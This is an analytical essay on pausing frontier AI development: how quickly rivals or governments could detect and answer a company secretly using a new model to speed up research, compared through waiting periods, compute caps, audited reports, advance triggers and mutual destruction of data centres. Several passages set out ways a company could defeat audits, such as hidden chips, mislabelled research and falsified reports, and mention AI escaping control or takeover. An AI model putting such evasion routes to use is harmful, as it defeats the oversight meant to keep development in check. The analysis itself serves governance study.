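A company that takes five months to respond would miss a three-month breakout window even if it detected the breach on the first day. If it could respond in two weeks, it would have about 11 weeks to find the evidence. Response times vary more among states, and the difference between the Cuba and missile treaty responses came mostly from how clear the evidence was and how urgent the danger seemed. Evidence of an AI breakout would probably be less clear than a photograph of a missile, but the danger could be just as urgent.

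### Which answer works in time?

Resuming its own research is the only response A can start without anybody's permission, but it doesn't slow B's project. If B works at four times the ordinary speed and A, with older models, manages only twice the ordinary speed, then each month A falls behind by another two months of ordinary progress. A might do better if B's methods leaked or if A had many more chips.

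If a government has authority over B, its orders can take effect within days. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh. Claude Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 and was back by July 2, so the government must have acted within about three days of its release, far quicker than most responses between states. But a sales ban does not stop a company from using a model in its own research. That would take a different order and someone on site to check that B obeyed. American courts can also issue emergency orders within a day, but they need a legal wrong to act on, and breaking a voluntary pause may not be one.

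Sanctions are slower. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the Natanz plant became public. A single government can restrict chip exports much faster because it doesn't need the Security Council's agreement, but the exporter and the buyer both adapt. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a slightly slower version within about a month. The US government took another year to ban that version. Even a perfect export ban would do little against a breakout on chips that B already owned, though it would matter more if B had to maintain its lead for years.

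Force can stop a project outright, but governments hesitate to use it on uncertain evidence. Israel obtained photographs of Syria's secret reactor in early 2007 and asked the United States to destroy it. President George W. Bush declined because American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons program. Israel bombed the reactor on September 6, about six months after obtaining the photographs. Hackers who had already broken into B's data center could act within hours, but B might restore its systems from backups.

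| Answer | Who can use it | Likely time to take effect | Effect on a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming research | Any company or state | A week to several months | B continues, and A may still fall further behind |
| Government order | A government with authority over B | Days with a suitable law; months or more without one | Can stop B, if inspectors check |
| Sanctions or chip restrictions | Governments | Days to impose; months to years to hurt | Little effect on chips B already has |
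| Sabotage or bombing | Rival states | Hours if prepared; otherwise months | Can stop B's known sites, at the risk of war |

The responses fast enough for a short window are therefore mostly available to a government dealing with its own companies. Between rival states, only force could stop B quickly, and force requires more certainty than any other response.

### How far behind is a company that paused?

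How long a response takes depends on what the company stopped. In late November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reason for calling this a substantial delay: the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

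If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks while a rival worked at double the old pace, it would have fallen behind by about three months of ordinary progress. That could be a company's entire lead over its nearest American competitor. The actual delay probably set Anthropic back less, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait for a run to begin. A company that paused both large runs and small experiments for six months would fall behind the same rival by a year of ordinary progress, enough to erase the usual American lead over China.

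Restarting takes time too. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend. They could presumably return within days, but a new large training run would take months. Improving an existing model might produce something useful in weeks, but the improved model would be unlikely to match a new generation that a rival had trained in the meantime.

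Some people have the opposite worry, that AI development might never restart after a stop. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of an extremely long stop low because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. She is probably right over decades, but that doesn't help a company that has to be back at full speed in two months.

### Should a company stop alone?

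These costs were at issue in a public dispute in November 2026. Scott Alexander had published an essay, *Against SURA*, opposing "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop building dangerous AI even if nobody else does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's complaint that this view has no plan for what happens if the race continues. Anthropic had made a related point in June, warning that a unilateral slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

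In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog, makes fun of people who hear "mutual pause" and answer as though only one side would stop. But the speaker who supports a pause concedes that China might agree to one and then secretly defect.

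If no wider agreement is possible, Alexander falls back on what he calls Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The safety-minded companies build up as large a lead as they can, then pause together shortly before AI becomes really dangerous. They use the lead to make one system safe and release it just before their rivals catch up. The economist Nicholas Decker defends the logic behind this plan in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues that a company needs a lead to take costly safety measures, and that if the leaders paused now, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

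Plan C also depends on detection, because the leaders would have to know how far behind their rivals were. If they overestimated the gap, a less careful developer could overtake them while they were still working on safety. If they underestimated it, they would release a system that was less safe than they had time to make it.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research as well. The company sets its own terms, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition. It moves its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and starts training again if other companies do not follow.

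Irving also denies that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and guesses about their strategy, which companies seldom do. Google's response to ChatGPT fits this, since Google was reacting to a product that anyone could try. If Irving is right, B has little reason to fear A's threat to resume, however good A's monitoring is.

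The same objection applies to part of Irving's own plan, because the company that paused has to judge whether others have followed. A fixed end date would make that easier, because the company could resume after three months unless its rivals had shown that they had stopped. It would not need to prove that they were still racing. Against a rival working at double the old pace, a full three-month research pause would put the company six months of ordinary progress behind. That loss is serious but limited, and Alexander's objection is much stronger against a pause with no end date.

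Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for this, which he considers Alexander's best point. But he expects a reasonable push for unilateral stops to help a little even if the pause fails. Buterin objects on moral grounds. He sees Plan C as a politer form of the belief that the good side should race ahead to keep power from the bad side, and a rule that every side could use to justify racing is a bad rule. A rival who heard a company announce Plan C would also have reason to doubt any promise by that company to slow down.

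### A hotline and an accord without penalties

The United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit of September 23–25, 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026), and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing early warnings of potential threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, 2026).

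A hotline can shorten the first step of a response. During the Cuban crisis, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, which is why the two powers set up their first direct link the next year. If American analysts saw a sudden jump in activity at a Chinese data center, officials could ask about it the same day, and an honest answer might prevent a false alarm. But the announcements don't require either government to answer or to admit inspectors, and a deliberate speed-up in research may not count as an "incident".

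Besides the pledge on outside auditors, the White House accord commits the American companies that signed it to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact*, 2026). A company could speed up its research tenfold without breaking either promise. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. It names no enforcer and sets no penalty for a breach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

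Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members. A board with legal powers could both rule that a breach had occurred and decide whether to respond. Without one, the main penalty for breaking the accord is bad publicity. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But Iklé's doubts about public opinion apply here, and public anger that takes months to build would come too late for a breakout that lasts weeks.

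The companies also cannot easily enforce an agreement among themselves. A can lawfully decide on its own to resume its research. But if it joined other companies in ruling that B had cheated, or in cutting off B's access to chips or cloud computing, they could face antitrust claims on top of the risk that Felstead sees in the pause itself. The Justice Department will say in advance whether it would challenge such a plan, but its target for answering some requests is 60 to 90 days. During the 2020 pandemic, it promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days. Whatever it answered, a private company such as B could still sue.

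## Can the lag be shortened or the breakout slowed?

Waiting periods and caps on computing power could lengthen the breakout window. Regular reports and open research could give rivals evidence sooner, and triggers agreed in advance could speed up their response. But a company planning a breakout is unlikely to follow rules that would slow it down, so several of these measures work only on companies that keep their commitments.

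### Making new models wait

Normally a company starts using a new model for research as soon as the model passes internal checks. Under a waiting period, the company must keep doing research with older models for a fixed time. This leaves time to test the new model and interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. In November Amodei proposed that the law require such a wait for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially.

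Anthropic's own waiting period, which the company calls an experiment, is 14 days. According to the terms quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the period starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, and until it ends the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

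A law would have to define when the wait starts, because a company produces many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when the company files a version's hash, a short fingerprint of the exact numbers that make up the model, with an auditor. Until the wait ended, the company could keep training that version but could use it only for safety tests. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The hash proves which version the company filed and when, without revealing the model, but it does nothing about a version the company never files.

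Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time such measures would gain:

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
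| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the shorter period assume that companies observe it throughout the takeoff. All the figures are medians of wide distributions. Pretraining delays gain so little because research continues during them, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates their effect. Anthropic also used its six-week delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, a benefit that a forecast of capabilities leaves out.

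If the breakout begins once AI already does the research, only part of the projected delay lengthens the breakout window. The time between the two milestones grows by roughly one and a half to three months under the longer waiting period, and by about two weeks under Anthropic's shorter one.

Häggström, who wants the companies to stop altogether, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to escape human control and that no progress happens during the waits, which gives a total delay of 84 days. Lifland's projection from the forecasting model is about a third of that, so Häggström's estimate is more favorable to Anthropic. Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period of 60 to 90 days unless competitors do the same, which would make it a conditional commitment too.

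Lifland and colleagues have suggested a stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They point out that such a rule has its largest effect when progress is fast. If a new model would raise the speed-up factor to 5, keeping it out of research for 75 days holds back about ten months of ordinary progress, after subtracting the work done at the old pace in the meantime. Someone who expects no such acceleration should expect the rule to hold back little progress.

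The same arithmetic makes a long wait more tempting to break. Suppose the new model would let B work five times as fast as before while everyone else's pace stayed the same. Using it 14 days early would give B a lead of nearly two months, and using it 75 days early would extend that to about ten months.

### Limiting the chips for research

A cap on computing power limits the share of a company's chips that it may use to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts training, experiments on algorithms and data, and the work of AI systems that assist with either toward that share. In the paper's illustration, the share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% and safety research also gets more chips. The company can therefore earn money from chips it may no longer use for capabilities research.

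Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Larsen's earlier best guess was that a tenth of the computing power would make the explosion six times slower. That implies that cutting the share from 66% to 15% would make it about three times slower, so a six-month takeoff would last about 19 months, which is a similar delay. The two estimates are hardly independent, since both come from the same group. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

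The cap has to cover research as well as large training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if only the runs stop, researchers will accumulate unused improvements. The next approved run could then produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and another country could steal the improvements in the meantime. A company planning a breakout would also have these improvements ready on the first day.

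Caps take effect at once, while waiting periods do more later in the takeoff. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, an informal comparison by elifland and romeo (2026), rates caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and using both as best if politics allowed it. Caps also make a breakout easier to detect. A company that went from using 15% of its chips for AI R&D back to 66% would have to take about half its chips away from other uses, mostly serving customers, who might notice slower service or higher prices. A company that breaks a waiting period only has to give some of its researchers a better model.

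Any such rule depends on distinguishing capabilities research from other work. Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving perhaps 25% of a company's chips for safety research and requiring it to publish nearly all the code and results. The company could still use those chips to make its models more capable, but it would pay for all the work and share the benefit with its competitors. This weakens the motive to cheat, and no one has to prove what a particular experiment was for.

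A complete ban on training would arguably be easier for rival states to verify than a cap, as Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Under a ban, inspectors would need to confirm only that the chips were running permitted models. A cap would let some training continue, but inspectors would have to check that it stayed within agreed limits. Neither kind of check is ready. According to David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

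### Reports every week or two

To confirm that a company is obeying a waiting period, an auditor has to know that none of its chips are running the new model for research. Lifland lists several ways a company could get around a partial check. It could run the model on chips the auditor doesn't know about, have the version it sells to customers do research and bring the results back, or use a competitor's model. He concludes that nearly every rule about pace, including a waiting period, requires an account of all the company's computing power.

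Dean and Larsen (2026), the longer version of the Larsen and Dean proposal, describes how to produce one. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the model and the amount of computing. Software and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor checks all of this, and false figures should eventually carry the same liability as false financial statements.

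Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a determined cheat could defeat this basic method. Their main worries include a company using computing power outside its own walls or labeling capabilities research as something harmless. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's chips, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%. By Larsen's ratio, its research would go about 30% faster. The audit would miss a breach of that size but should catch a return to 66%.

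Chip totals also miss a breakout in which B stays within its cap but uses a much better model. The reports would therefore need to include the date each new model went into use and the scores of the best internal model. Most of this information already exists inside the companies, so reporting it every week need not take much longer than reporting it every quarter. It is unclear whether companies would agree, since Anthropic dropped from METR's autumn assessment the information on how it divides its computing power.

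Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes another way to keep outsiders informed, which is to allow companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. Everyone could then test the best model that companies could lawfully use, and progress too fast for that model would look suspicious. He calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its public models on the company's index. At 14 points a year, that is roughly four months of ordinary progress that outsiders could not see.

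### Opening the research itself

*AI 2040* goes much further, with what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Everyone can see almost anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or the design of a model, and anyone can run the same experiments. The finished models stay locked away from both researchers and the public. If one country dislikes something another is doing, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it.

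Cotra's assessment draws on her work auditing several companies for a METR review, which she describes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). She had to explain in advance how every question related to the risk of misaligned AI. She could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so she had little chance of discovering a problem nobody had thought of. The answers came through lawyers and communications staff. She thinks open research would make it "almost trivial" to check whether a company follows a rule. Researchers at competing companies, who know best what to look for, could then raise the alarm in real time.

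Cotra also thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up most of the value of their trade secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

Openness also makes a later breakout faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that under *AI 2040* China would catch up with American algorithms and nearly catch up in computing power, so it would be much better placed if the agreement collapsed. A covert project could also use the published methods. A state that meant to cheat would do its forbidden research elsewhere and publish only the rest.

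The usual reply is that rivals can disclose indicators, such as the fraction of chips devoted to research, without disclosing methods, much as METR did with its estimate of Anthropic's pace. For companies under one government, this seems better than sharing methods, because an inspector can see the details behind the figures. But indicators reveal only the kinds of breach that somebody thought to measure, a problem Cotra ran into. A state that distrusts its rival may also need to see some of the methods before it believes the figures.

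### Triggers agreed in advance

Most of the response lag in past cases was spent arguing about whether a breach had occurred and what to do about it. A trigger agreed in advance settles both questions. It consists of an observable event, such as using a model for research before its waiting period ends, and a response that follows within a fixed number of days. Lifland distinguishes pacing that depends on stated conditions from limits that officials adjust as they go, without saying in advance what would prompt a change. Adjustable limits allow more judgment, but each adjustment reopens those arguments.

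A waiting period allows one quick response to a breakout. If A has a finished model still in its waiting period, the trigger can end that period, and A can start using the model for research the same day. A company that had delayed its pretraining would still be months from having such a model.

The trigger also has to fire early enough to leave time to stop B. Suppose again that B works at five times the old pace and A keeps to the old pace, so B's lead grows by four months every month, and that a 12-month lead would be decisive. If a government order would take two months to stop B, the trigger has to fire by the time B is four months ahead. If the order would take one month, the trigger need not fire until B is eight months ahead.

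The difference matters because of false alarms. The monthly scores in the earlier auditing example scatter by about 4 points around a trend of 14 points a year. Ignoring the wait for each new score, a trigger set at a four-month lead would go off by mistake about every eight months, and one set at an eight-month lead about every eight years. Saving a month in the response therefore helps a great deal, because it lets the parties wait for much better evidence.

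The margin between states is larger, but the lags are also longer. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Under their proposal, the United States could relax its limits if China accelerated and tighten them if China adopted similar ones. But if evidence of Chinese progress were four months old when it arrived, and an American training run took three months, the United States would have to restart while China still appeared to be seven months from catching up to avoid being overtaken.

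An automatic response can also turn a mistake into a race. If A resumes because of a false alarm, B sees A break the limit and resumes too, and B's next report then seems to confirm A's fear. The parties can reduce this danger by making the first response mild. A suspicious score could trigger an inspection within two days and let A prepare to resume, but A could resume only after a confirmed breach. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose scheme relies on sabotage, likewise want states to make clear to each other beforehand how they would escalate, and to make data centers more transparent. These intermediate steps are less useful when the window is very short, because each one takes time.

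### Destroying the chips

A long agreement creates a further danger if chips keep accumulating, because any later intelligence explosion would be faster. Forethought compares this buildup to dry tinder. In *AI 2040*, software progress pauses in about 2030, but the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. In Gan's model, the window also shrinks as chips accumulate, but the problem is milder.

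No company or government could deliberate that quickly, so *AI 2040* relies on mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them an encrypted message. China puts its own in Canada under the same terms. If either side breaks the agreement, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the violator's data centers.

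This is the only one of these measures designed to stop a party that has already cheated. Forethought doubts that it would work. If detection took days, the explosion might already be over. A cheat could disable the shutdown mechanism, defend its data centers or copy its model elsewhere before the attack. And the injured country might decide not to act, because the cheat would destroy its data centers in return. The fear of retaliation, which in nuclear deterrence stops a country from attacking first, would here stop it from punishing a breach.

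China would have a particular reason to hesitate. By 2040 in the scenario, it has more than half as many chips as the United States. But each country also keeps some chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If both sides destroyed all their chips except those in storage, China would be left with a tenth as many as the United States. They would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then make up much of the economy.

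Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to discover a mistake. A company that resumes research because of a false alarm can stop again, but a mistaken bombing would leave two nuclear powers without most of their computing power and probably close to war.

Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and allow slow software progress. A later breakout would then be slower, but software is harder to keep out of covert projects. Lifland and colleagues think companies under one government have less need for mutual destruction, partly because domestic limits would not last long enough for so many spare chips to build up.

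### A three-month window with all three measures

Suppose A and B are companies under one government, and A has no model to match B's newest one. If B immediately used that model for research, B would work at five times the old pace and gain a decisive 12-month lead in 90 days. If A took three months on average to detect a breach and then needed two months to respond, it would have a 28% chance of responding in time.

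The government now adds a 75-day waiting period and a weekly report on every model and chip. It also adds a rule that an order to stop takes effect within 14 days after an auditor confirms that B has used the model early.

If B complies, it reports the new model by day 7 and cannot use it for research until day 75. Even if nobody acted on the warning, B's lead would not become decisive until day 165. The government would have more than five months to test the model and, if necessary, extend the wait.

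If B cheats, it uses the model from the first day and the window is still 90 days. The outcome then depends on the reports:

| B's conduct | A has evidence | The answer takes effect | B's lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Day 7, of the new model | No breach to answer | Day 165 |
| Cheats, and the weekly report shows it | Day 14, after a week to confirm it | Day 28, when B is less than four months ahead | Day 90 |
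| Cheats and falsifies the reports | Day 90 on average | Day 104 on average | Day 90 |

If the reports are false, A again depends on audits and whistleblowers. If these still take three months on average to detect a breakout, the trigger raises A's chance of responding in time from 28% to 57%, because the response itself is much shorter. If stronger auditing cuts the average to one month, the chance is 92%. The waiting period does not raise either figure.

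If A and B were rival states, nobody could give the order to stop. A trigger set in advance could free A to resume its research, but if A still needed two months to return to full speed, its chance would be 63% with the stronger auditing and 28% without it.
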